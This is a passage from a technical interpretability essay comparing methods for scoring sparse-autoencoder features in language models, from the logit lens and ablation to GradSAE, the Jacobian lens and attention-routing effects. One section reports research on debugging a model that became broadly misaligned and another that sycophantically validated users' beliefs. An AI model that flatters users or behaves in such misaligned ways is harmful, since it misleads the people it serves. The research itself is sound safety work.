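Liu and Deng then ablated 100 coherent features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each one with an incoherent feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing a coherent feature changed the next-token logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for incoherent features. The experiment confirms that the logit lens works for the features it can describe. But it measured the effect of each incoherent feature on only one token's logit in the next-token prediction, so these features could still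 have large effects on other tokens or at later positions.

Some of the incoherent features probably act through attention. In most layers of both Gemma models, they aligned more strongly on average with the next layer's queries and keys than coherent features did, although the two groups overlapped substantially. This is suggestive at best, since alignment in the weights doesn't measure an effect on a prediction, and a feature that changes a query acts at its own position. More direct evidence comes from Liu and Deng, who ablated features that their weight analysis had flagged as attractive targets for attention. This changed the attention from later positions 9 to 37 times as much as ablating a matched feature did. They point out that reading a feature through its tokens cannot reveal such a role.

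Own-position ablation captures more of a feature's effects than the logit lens, because the rerun includes the MLPs and heads at the source position. But it still gives zero for the example feature. The later predictions would reveal the effect, but the score ignores them if the text continues past $s$, and the model never computes them if the researcher cuts the text off at $s$.

An own-position score captures the whole effect of a feature in the output of a model's last attention layer, because no later attention layer can move the feature's effects to other positions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines one such feature, for the word "board", in a two-layer model. The feature comes almost entirely from an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. When the researchers ablated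 the feature across 10 million tokens of text, 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

Suppose someone scores a feature for "board" at the word's earlier occurrence, before the head has copied the information. The word has already appeared at that position, so the feature may do little for the next prediction. An own-position score would then be near zero before the copying and high after it.

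Testing more text doesn't correct this error. If a feature affects only later positions, its own-position score is zero on every text, so the average is zero too. Some researchers call this tendency to overlook distant effects locality bias.

### Attribution to one chosen output

The method Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't have this problem because they take the gradient of an output at the end of the prompt, and that gradient reaches earlier features through attention. They subtract a baseline from the output's logit, either the logit of one other token or the average logit over all tokens.

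Templeton and colleagues give an example in which John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the model has to complete "John feels". They scored features on the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". One of the top two features marks a need or desire to be alone and is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other marks sadness and is active on "John feels". An own-position score for the first feature at "alone" would measure how much it helps to predict "right", the next word of the quotation, but would not measure its effect on "sad".

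*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar effect, from features for "large" at token position 5 to the logit of "small" at position 8, the last in the prompt. In a model trained further to use sparse attention, five heads carry this effect directly from position 5 to position 8. In the original model, more than forty heads are involved. The example above has a single head, but in an ordinary model each head may account for only a small part of a feature's later effect.

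Attribution to one output has a different weakness, because the score depends on which output the researcher picks. For the example feature, the score is 1.8 at the second later position but only 0.15 at the first or fourth, and it would be zero at a position that doesn't attend to the source. The researcher can still find the effect by picking a different output, which isn't possible with an own-position score.

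The choice of baseline can also produce a zero. Suppose a feature raises the logit of every city name by the same amount. It then has no effect on the difference between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany", even though it may be why the model names a city at all. If the baseline is instead the average logit over all tokens, the feature gets a positive score. Templeton and colleagues found that with some baselines, attribution and ablation identified features broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than continuing the sentence another way.

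GradSAE, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, introduced, scores features on a given answer $\mathcal{Y}$. If $H_{n,c}$ is the activation of feature $c$ at input position $n$, and the prompt has $N$ positions, the score is

$$g_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\,p(\mathcal{Y})}{\partial H_{n,c}}\,H_{n,c}$$

where $p(\mathcal{Y})$ stands for the model's logits on the answer. The sum runs over the positions where the feature might be active. It therefore combines all the feature's appearances in the prompt, but it measures each of them against the same answer. This differs from summing one appearance's effects over many later outputs.

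GradSAE also keeps only features with a positive total, so it leaves out those that work against the answer and those whose positive and negative contributions cancel. Dividing by $N$ makes the scores smaller but doesn't change the ranking within a prompt.

| Score | Output covered | Result for the example feature |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The direct route to the readout, on no particular text | No meaningful tokens |
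| Own-position ablation | The prediction at the source position | 0 |
| Attribution to one chosen token | One prediction, at a position the researcher picks | Between 0.15 and 1.8 for the four later positions |
| GradSAE | A given answer, averaged over positions in the prompt | 0.018, if the answer is the token with the 1.8 effect and the prompt has 100 tokens |

Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The answers are about three words long. They used an SAE on layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Removing the top-ranked feature at every position lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 100% to 80%, and removing the top ten lowered it to 51%. When they ranked features by average activation instead, the shares were 95% and 92%. Removing the roughly 51 features with the lowest positive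 scores left 98% of the answers correct.

At layer 31, the gap between the two rankings was even wider. Removing about 51 of the features ranked highest by GradSAE left 7% of answers correct, compared with 70% when features were ranked by activation. So attribution to a particular answer works well for finding the features that matter for it, including those active much earlier in the passage.

### When a narrow target is right

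One could reply that a low score for features that affect only other outputs is what a researcher wants. Someone who asks why the model answered "Boston" is looking for the features that led to "Boston". Templeton and colleagues used their question about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team to check whether their method finds features relevant to a specific completion, or just features related to the subject.

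The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. A broader score might also have ranked the California feature highly because of its effects on other outputs, which would have made this answer harder to explain.

I think this reply is right, but only for conclusions about the chosen output. A low score for that output, such as California's for "Boston", is a poor reason to call a feature inactive in general, remove it from a dictionary, or leave it out of a list of features to monitor.

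Because removing the features that GradSAE scored low barely changed the model's answers, Shu and colleagues infer that the vast majority of features have no influence on its output. Their experiment supports this only for the short answers they tested. They also found that the highest-scoring features for two different questions about the same passage had about 50% in common, compared with 90% when they ranked features by activation. These comparisons change the prompt as well as the answer, so the change in answer may not fully explain why the highest-scoring features differ.

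The lowest-scoring sets had only 0.15% in common, but this is weak evidence that a feature with no influence on one answer matters for another. These sets contain the smallest positive scores, and many features may have almost equal scores near zero. Tiny changes could then reorder them completely without making any of them important. The 50% overlap between the highest-scoring sets is much better evidence that influence depends on the target.

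A narrow target can also fail when the researcher cares about a single behaviour, if that behaviour extends over many tokens. Templeton and colleagues found attribution useful for identifying features that contribute to refusals of harmful requests. But a refusal is a whole passage, and the difference between two possible next tokens is only a proxy for it. A feature that determines which reason the model gives two sentences later might have no effect on the refusal's first word. The same problem arises with the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the final word of a line is a good target for the "rabbit" feature but the first word may be a poor one.

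The reply is usually even weaker for own-position scores. A researcher who picks "Boston" as the target wants to explain "Boston", whereas an own-position score uses whichever prediction comes right after the feature is active. That target is right for measuring a feature's effect on the next token, and for features that no later attention layer can read. There is no particular reason to prefer it for most other purposes.

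Choosing a better single target requires knowing roughly where the effect will arrive. This is easy with a short factual prompt, because the answer comes at the end. In ordinary text, there may be hundreds of later positions and no obvious candidate. If a feature has a strong effect at only one of a hundred later positions, a target picked at random from them will miss it 99 times out of 100.

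## Adding up effects over later positions

A researcher who doesn't know where a feature's effect will arrive can measure it at every later position and combine the results into one score, a summed sensitivity. For a feature active at source position $s$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the score is computed from the row of numbers $E_{s \to s}, E_{s \to s+1}, \ldots, E_{s \to T}$. Several ways of combining these numbers are reasonable, and they can rank the same two features in different orders.

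### Five rules for combining effects

The simplest rule adds the effects with their signs. Other rules drop the signs before adding, divide by the number of positions, or keep only the largest effect:

$$S_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{t=s}^{T} E_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{t=s}^{T} \left|E_{s \to t}\right|$$

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{T} E_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{s \le t \le T} \left|E_{s \to t}\right|$$

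Starting at $s+1$ instead of $s$ leaves out the own-position effect.

All four rules need a chosen output $y_t$ at each position, such as the logit of the correct next token. The fifth compares whole distributions. Let $p_t$ be the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, and let $\tilde{p}_t$ be the distribution after ablating the feature at $s$. Then

$$S_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=s}^{T} \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{\tilde{p}_t(v)}$$

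The inner sum, over the vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Rofin and colleagues use this measure in their ablations of Gemma 2 2B, on texts chosen around the token where each feature is most active.

Three features show how the rules differ. Feature A affects only the prediction at its own position. Feature B is the one from the earlier worked example. Feature C helps the prediction of one later token and hurts the prediction of the next by the same amount.

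| Feature | Own-position effect | Effects at the four later positions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.15, 1.8, 0.3, 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9, −0.9, 0, 0 |

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-position effect alone | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | A, C, B |
| Signed sum | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | B, A, C |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | B, C, A |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.02 | B, A, C |
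| Maximum | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | B, A, C |
| Summed KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.20 | B, C, A |

The last row assumes that the correct token has a 50% probability at every position when the feature is present, and that ablation changes no other logit. The divergence at a position with effect $E$ is then $\ln \cosh(E/2)$.

B moves from last place to first under every rule that covers later positions. C's rank depends on the rule, because its two large effects cancel in the signed sum. If $y_t$ is the log-probability of the actual next token, the signed sum estimates how much a feature raises the log-probability of the whole text, and C contributes almost nothing to that. But a small signed sum doesn't show that C is inactive, since C changes two predictions by nearly as much as A changes one.

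The sum of absolute values gets C right in this sense, but it no longer shows whether a feature makes the text more or less likely. Summed KL divergence doesn't show this either, but it includes changes in the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so it can detect a feature that only shifts probability among the incorrect tokens.

KL divergence also gives more weight to concentrated effects, because for small effects it grows roughly with the square of $E$. In the setting of the table, one effect of 1.5 gives a divergence of 0.26, while ten effects of 0.15 give 0.03 in total, although the sum of absolute values is 1.5 in both cases. The divergence also depends on the model's confidence. At a position where the correct token has a probability of 99%, B's effect of 1.8 would give a divergence of 0.03 instead of 0.36. A feature that mostly acts on tokens the model already predicts with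 high probability can therefore have a large attribution and a tiny KL divergence.

### What one backward pass can and cannot give

The signed sum is by far the cheapest rule to compute, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\sum_{t=s}^{T} a\left(\nabla_{x_s} y_t \cdot d\right) = a\left(\nabla_{x_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\right) \cdot d$$

One backward pass from the sum of all the outputs gives the gradient at every source position, and therefore a score for every active feature in the text. The sum on the right can include outputs at positions before $s$ because their gradient at $s$ is zero.

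The same pass cannot give the sum of absolute values, because the contributions from different later positions have merged into one vector by the time the gradient reaches $s$. For C, the 0.9 and the −0.9 have already cancelled, so taking the absolute value gives 0.1 instead of 1.9. Computing the sum of absolute values or the maximum requires a separate backward pass from each later position, which means about 1,000 passes instead of one for a text of 1,000 tokens.

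Ablating every active feature would still take far more compute. With 300 active features per token, the same text would need 300,000 forward passes. For a handful of features, though, ablation takes less, because one rerun is enough to measure a feature's effect on all later positions.

There is also a compromise between one pass and a thousand. Multiply each output by a random sign before adding, run the backward pass, and square each feature's score. Over many random draws, the cross terms average out and leave

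$$\sum_{t=s}^{T} E_{s \to t}^2$$

in which nothing can cancel. This sum is 1.63 for C and 1.0 for A. With 32 draws, the standard error is at most about 25% of the true value. That is too noisy for close comparisons but good enough to stop a feature like C from passing as inactive.

For the signed sum, one extra backward pass is enough to separate a feature's effect at its own position from its effects at later positions. In this pass, the researcher blocks gradients from flowing between positions, so each output's gradient reaches only its own position. This gives every feature's own-position effect, and subtracting that from the full signed sum leaves the later-position effects.

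### How text length changes the score

Suppose B is active at the start of a text with 1,000 later positions and still affects only four of them. Its signed sum remains 2.4, but its mean falls from 0.48 to 0.0024. A fixed threshold on the mean could therefore classify B as active in the short text and inactive in the long one, even though its effects are the same in both.

The mean ranks features exactly as the signed sum does if they all have the same number of later positions, but a feature near the end of a text has few. If A is active with four tokens left, its mean is 0.2, more than 80 times B's. The mean therefore favours late features that act immediately, the bias that summing over later positions should remove.

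Sums have the opposite problem. A feature that shifts each of 1,000 later outputs by 0.005 has an absolute sum of 5, about twice B's, even though it doesn't noticeably change any prediction. Some of that total may be approximation error, which can't cancel once the signs are removed. The maximum is less sensitive to this accumulation, but it ignores how many predictions change, so a feature that changes one prediction by 1.8 gets the same score as one that changes fifty by 1.8. Reporting the maximum next to the sum is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

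Rofin and colleagues avoid most of the length problem by giving every feature the same window of ten following tokens. They also leave out features whose ablation has no substantial effect on any of the tokens, which amounts to a threshold on the maximum effect.

### The Jacobian lens

The most prominent method that includes later positions is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed at Anthropic and described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It extends the logit lens. Before reading a vector from the middle of the model, it translates the vector into the form that the final layers use, taking into account the vector's possible effects at later positions.

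It starts with a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough change the relationship is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over source positions, over present and later target positions, and over texts:

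$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text resembling the model's pretraining data. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation $h$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\right)$$

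Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Applying the same matrix to a feature's decoder vector instead of an activation gives the tokens that the feature's direction promotes on average.

One of their experiments shows a clear delayed effect. They told Claude that they might have injected a thought into its activations and asked it to name the thought. They then added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the tokens of the user's message. In most trials, Claude named the injected word at the point in its answer where the word belonged, and the injection didn't make it say the word any earlier. Averaging over all positions in the answer would dilute this effect considerably.

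The lens computes its matrix with the single-pass trick described above. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of how much compute the method needs, explains that each backward pass starts from one coordinate of the final residual stream, at all valid target positions at once. The number of passes per text therefore equals the width of the residual stream, 1,024 for GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the lens on 100 texts took 40 minutes on one L4 GPU. Keeping the target positions separate would require up to 128 times as many passes for sequences of 128 tokens, which would be impractical, so the lens computes only a signed total over those positions.

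### A mean in the formula and a sum in the code

The formula for $J_\ell$ contains an average over later positions, but the published pseudocode adds them up and averages only over source positions and texts. The description of *jacobian-lens*, the companion code, confirms that the code takes a sum over targets. For a text with $n$ positions there are $n(n+1)/2$ pairs with $t' \ge t$. Write $J_{t \to t'}$ for the Jacobian of one pair. If the formula weights every pair equally, the two versions are

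$$J^{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{n(n+1)} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \ge t} J_{t \to t'} \qquad\qquad J^{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \ge t} J_{t \to t'} = \frac{n+1}{2}\,J^{\text{mean}}$$

So they differ by a constant factor, which is 64.5 for sequences of 128 tokens. Two independent reimplementations confirm this. *JLence* averages over all pairs and checks the result at the last layer, where each position can affect only itself. The diagonal entries are exactly $2/(n+1)$. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* follows the reference code, and its Jacobian at the target layer is exactly the identity matrix. The ratio between the two results is $(n+1)/2$.

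The factor doesn't affect the list of tokens, because the normalisation step removes it. It would matter in three other situations. Someone who steers a model by adding an unnormalised lens vector would need a different coefficient. If the texts had different lengths, the code would give longer ones more weight. If someone read the formula as a separate average over later positions for each source, pairs near the end of a text would count for more, and the two matrices would no longer be proportional. The last position would count most, because its only target is itself, so *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* leaves it out.

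### Leaving out the present or the future

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens. The self-only version keeps just the effect at the source position ($t' = t$), and the future-only version keeps just the effects at later positions ($t' > t$). Other versions freeze attention, target the last layer instead of the second-to-last, or take medians across texts instead of means.

Gurnee and colleagues evaluated five recipes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with means and with medians, on prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. In one test, they checked whether the concept's word ranked among the lens's top tokens at any layer. In the other, they removed the lens's direction for that word and measured the change in the output by KL divergence. They report that the recipes performed fairly consistently.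 Means with the second-to-last layer as the target did slightly better at finding the concepts, and freezing attention sometimes increased the effect of removing the directions.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, commissioned by Anthropic, interprets the same results as showing that most of the lens's advantage over the plain logit lens comes from including later tokens. According to the reviewer, versions of the lens that use a single token position do only mildly better than the plain logit lens. The reviewer gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where the model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", even though that word is unlikely to come next and is likely to come later.

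These two readings can both be true if the logit lens and the best recipe score fairly close together on these tests. The tests may well narrow the gap because, as the reviewer notes, a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, and many concepts are still present in the late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues apparently saw larger differences in earlier layers when they looked at individual examples.

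The similar scores don't show that own-position and later-position effects are interchangeable for a single feature. If a feature has no effect at its own position in any text, the self-only lens maps its direction to zero, but the future-only lens might not. Both lenses can still find "basketball" because the model outputs the word immediately in many texts and later in many texts.

The own-position part also contains a large piece unrelated to what the model has learned, because the residual stream passes every vector straight through. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* found that lens directions from a randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with those from the fully trained one, but only 0.008 after the researcher subtracted this pass-through part. A total that mixes present and later positions can therefore look stable mainly because of the pass-through, which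 is a good reason to report the two separately.

On the medium-sized GPT-2, the lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens did. *Anthropic's J-Lens* attributes this to a few strong directions that favour grammar and punctuation, and fixes it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$. This in effect gives the direct route at the source position more weight, so the improvement in next-token prediction is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, through most of the network, their lens agreed with the model's own next-token predictions less than the logit lens did. They don't regard this as a defect, since they didn't design the lens to predict the next token.

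A researcher can also restrict which later positions count. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts the lens to models that take both images and text, and counts effects only at text positions. The sum for an image token then excludes the token's own position, so it includes only effects that arrive through attention. This seems better than counting every position if the task is to explain what the model says about an image.

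### An average over texts does not score one feature in one text

For a feature with direction $d$ and a token $v$ with unembedding vector $w_v$, the lens gives a rating of $w_v \cdot J_\ell\,d$ before normalisation. The feature's effect in one text is, to first order and again ignoring the final normalisation,

$$E_{s \to t} = a\; w_v \cdot J_{s \to t}\,d$$

The lens rating does not include the activation $a$, and it replaces this text's Jacobian with an average over a thousand other texts, so it describes what a direction usually does. This suits Gurnee and colleagues, who are looking for concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, because averaging filters out how a concept is used in one particular context.

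A feature's effect in one text can be much larger or smaller than its average effect over many texts. B's effect of 1.8 depends on a head that puts 60% of its attention on one token. If heads attend to such a token in only one text out of a hundred, the average effect is about a hundredth as large. A feature that promotes a word in questions and suppresses it in answers may get a rating of zero because the effects cancel. And a direction with a high rating may do nothing in a text where no later position reads it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanation of the method for a wider audience, likewise says that showing a direction plays a causal role in a particular prompt still takes an intervention. The reviewer adds that averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is crude and will miss some concepts and produce some false positives.

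### Scoring a feature on a whole completion

When a question concerns one response, a natural target is the probability of the entire response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this target at OpenAI to find features behind unwanted behaviour. They take a prompt and a completion the model has sampled, and compute the log-loss $L$, which combines the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the completion. A feature with decoder direction $d_i$ then gets the following score at prompt token $t$:

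$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(\nabla_{x_t} L \cdot d_i\right)\left((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ moved to its average value, so a positive score means the feature made the completion more likely. For simplicity, they skip the SAE's encoder and use the activation's projection onto $d_i$, so other features pointing partly the same way also contribute to the score. They average the scores over the prompt's tokens.

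The first token of the completion is a prediction made at the last token of the prompt. For every earlier prompt token, then, the whole score consists of later-position effects. And because $L$ is a single number, one backward pass covers millions of features and hundreds of predictions. The signs are meaningful here too, since the sum of log-probabilities over a completion is the log-probability of the model producing it:

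$$\log p(C \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k} \log p\left(c_k \mid \text{prompt},\, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}\right)$$

To focus on the behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion, without the behaviour, to the same prompt and subtract its scores from those of the first. The scores cancel for a feature that just makes the model write fluent English, because it supports both completions equally.

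They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution, using 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. They then steered models with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, and the average change was larger.

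The same feature ranked first in both cases. Its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and it is most active on heated political writing. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

This is good evidence that attribution to whole completions finds features with real influence. It is weaker evidence for adding up effects over positions, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their scores with differences in activation, not with attribution to a single well-chosen token. Steering also tests the effect of adding a direction, which may differ from the feature's effect in the original prompts.

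Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, score features on many completions of the same prompt instead of one or two. For a transcoder feature $j$ at a given layer and prompt position, with activation $h_j$, they compute the attribution to each token $y_k$ of a completion and average over the completion's $m$ tokens:

$$a[j] = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_{y_k}}{\partial h_j}$$

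The target $\tilde{\ell}_{y_k}$ is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Each completion gets a score for every feature at every prompt position. Unlike Cho and colleagues, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over prompt positions, so they can't tell where in the prompt a feature mattered.

They used the lists to group 500 answers sampled from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions. Groups based only on meaning contained answers with quite different attributions, and groups based only on attributions mixed different meanings. A feature's importance for one wording may therefore not carry over to another wording with the same meaning. Some of the difference may come from the wording itself, though, because each attribution targets a specific token's logit.

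Because the average keeps the sign of each effect, a feature that promotes the first half of an answer and suppresses the second half can drop off the list. The average also discards timing, so two very different features, one that affects only the first word and one that affects only the last, can have the same score.

### How far ahead to count

A short window misses late effects. Rofin and colleagues allow ten tokens, which would be too few for many rhymes like those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The Jacobian lens covers up to 127 tokens, but only for sources at the start of a sequence. On average a source has about 64 later positions, and the matrix does not include effects that arrive hundreds of tokens later.

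A longer window captures more effects but also more noise. When the relevant distance is unknown, it probably helps to plot the average absolute effect against the distance $t - s$ before choosing a window. If the curve is flat after 50 tokens and no individual position stands out, a longer window adds little. The plot requires the compute-intensive separate backward passes, but a sample of texts should be enough.

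### Fixed text or free generation

On a fixed text, the model receives the same tokens with and without the feature, so we can compare its predictions position by position. In free generation, this comparison stops working as soon as the two runs sample different tokens. At the twentieth token, one run may be in the middle of a list and the other at the end of a sentence. A large KL divergence between their predictions then mostly reflects the different texts.

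The usual solution is to sample a completion from the model and then treat it as fixed, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do. They recommend the model's own completions over ones written by a person or another model, because attribution is supposed to identify what caused the model to produce a completion, and there is no such cause for text the model would never have written.

Summing effects on log-probability connects the two settings. By the equation above, the change in the sum equals the change in the log-probability that the model freely generates this completion from the prompt, including effects that pass through sampled tokens. This holds only for log-probabilities, not for logits, absolute values or KL divergence.

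It also holds for only one completion at a time. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and a feature may make one wording less likely while making refusals in general more likely. To measure the feature's effect on refusal, one has to sample many answers with and without the feature and count the refusals, which is essentially what the graded steering experiments do.

### Removing a feature at one token or throughout a span

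So far the feature has been active at a single source position, but many features stay active over a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long SAE features remain active and how similar a model's activations are at distant positions. Features in deeper layers persist for longer, and layers with more persistent features have more similar activations at distant positions. Removing persistent features from the activations reduced this similarity, but removing a non-persistent feature did not. They didn't measure effects on predictions, so a persistent feature may have little influence on them.

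When a feature stays active over many tokens, removing it from only one is a poor test of its effect. Suppose B were active on 40 tokens in a row, and a later head spread its attention weight of 0.6 evenly over them, giving each a weight of 0.015. With an activation of 2 and a gain of 1.5, removing the feature from one token would change the later logit by only 0.045, while removing it from all 40 would change the logit by 1.8. Testing the tokens one at a time would therefore make the feature seem barely to matter. The other copies remain during each test because changing one position's activations in a layer doesn't affect any other position in that same layer.

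In this example, the 40 small effects add up to the effect of removing the whole span. That is because the attention weights are fixed and everything else is linear. In a real model the total can be larger or smaller, for example if later layers need only one intact copy of the information. Adding attributions over source positions as well as later positions gives a first-order estimate for the whole span:

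$$\sum_{s \in \text{span}} \; \sum_{t \ge s} E_{s \to t}$$

The signed version again needs only one backward pass. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over a prompt's tokens, which gives the same total divided by the number of tokens. But if later layers need only one copy, each gradient is close to zero, and so is the sum. Only ablating the entire span would reveal the effect.

Removing a feature over a span also mixes own-position effects with later-position effects, because a position in the middle of the span loses the feature both at earlier tokens and at its own. A researcher who wants only the later-position effect can count only the effects on predictions made after the span ends, but this misses anything the feature does through attention within the span.

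Another approach defines features over spans from the start. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using the average activation over each turn of a conversation. Each turn has one set of active features instead of one per token, and ablating a feature shifts every token of the turn by the same vector. They also built attribution graphs between turns and checked the estimated effects with interventions. For a long conversation, these graphs are far smaller than graphs with a node for every feature at every token.

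In one example from Der and colleagues, the model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. One of the most active turn-averaged features was for wrong answers to this type of puzzle. An ordinary SAE's top features for the turn, ranked by total activation, were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none were about the error. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to show such contrasts.

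Averaging over a turn loses detail, much as taking the mean over later positions dilutes an effect. A feature that is active on one token of a 351-token turn contributes only 1/351 of its activation to the average. Turn-averaged SAEs therefore suit features that persist, and they will probably miss a feature like the original B, which is active at a single token and mainly affects a single later prediction.

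## Features that change where later tokens attend

Adding up a feature's effects over later positions works only if the method can detect the individual effects. A feature can change a later prediction without attention copying its content there, because it can change which tokens an attention head attends to. Attribution with frozen attention assigns such a feature zero at every later position, so the total is also zero. Ordinary gradients include the change in attention but can understate it by a factor of more than a hundred.

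### The routing term

Take one attention head and a feature with direction $d$ and activation $a$ at source position $s$. A later position $t$ gives the source the attention score

$$z_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot W_K x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The feature is part of $x_s$, so it adds $a\,\kappa_t$ to this score. Here $\kappa_t = q_t \cdot W_K d / \sqrt{d_h}$ measures how well the feature's direction matches the query at $t$.

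Because the weights sum to one, a higher score for $s$ takes weight from every other position, in proportion to the weight that position already has:

$$\frac{\partial A_{ts}}{\partial z_{ts}} = A_{ts}(1 - A_{ts}), \qquad \frac{\partial A_{tj}}{\partial z_{ts}} = -A_{ts}A_{tj} \quad (j \ne s)$$

Write $o_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ for what the head would output if it put all its weight on position $j$. Its actual output is the weighted sum of these vectors, so

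$$\frac{\partial\,\text{head}_t}{\partial z_{ts}} = A_{ts}\,(o_s - \text{head}_t)$$

As before, let $u_t$ be the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the head's output. The feature's effect through the routing path is then, to first order,

$$E_{s \to t}^{\text{routing}} = A_{ts} \cdot a\,\kappa_t \cdot u_t \cdot (o_s - \text{head}_t)$$

This is the product of the attention weight, the feature's effect on the score, and the effect on the logit of the difference between the value at $s$ and the head's current output.

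The value-path effect was $a\,A_{ts}\,u_t \cdot W_{OV}\,d$, which is zero if the head doesn't copy the feature's direction. The routing term depends on $o_s$, which includes everything else the head can read at the source position, and doesn't contain $W_{OV}\,d$. For example, a feature that marks a token as the correct answer can make a head copy the letter "B" from that token, even if the head doesn't copy the feature itself.

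We can also write the difference as

$$o_s - \text{head}_t = (1 - A_{ts})(o_s - \bar{o})$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the average value at the other positions, weighted by attention. The routing term is therefore proportional to $A_{ts}(1 - A_{ts})$, which is 0.25 when the head gives the source half its attention and close to zero when it gives the source almost all or almost none. The term is also zero if the source and the other positions would affect the logit equally, since it then doesn't matter which one the head reads.

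Features can also change attention through queries. A feature at $s$ changes the query at $s$, and so how much that position attends to each earlier token. If a head in an earlier layer has copied the feature to $t$, the feature can also change the query at $t$, which affects the scores of all tokens up to $t$.

### When the softmax is saturated

Suppose a head at a later position divides its attention between the source and one other token, with scores of 8 and 0. The weight on the source is

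$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8}} \approx 0.9997$$

Suppose also that the feature contributes all 8 points of the source's score. The gradient predicts that removing the feature will lower the weight by $8 \times A(1-A)$, or about 0.003. Removing it actually makes the two scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5, a drop about 186 times as large as predicted.

Suppose the other content at the source adds 4 to the correct token's logit when the head gives the source full weight, and the other token adds nothing. Removing the feature then lowers the logit by 2.0. Ordinary attribution predicts a fall of 0.01, and attribution with frozen attention predicts no change.

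The error depends on where the score starts. This table uses the same head with different scores for the source, keeping the other token's score at 0:

| Source's score with the feature | Source's score without it | Actual change in the weight | Change the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.003 |
| −8 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.003 |
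| 0 | −8 | −0.50 | −2.0 |

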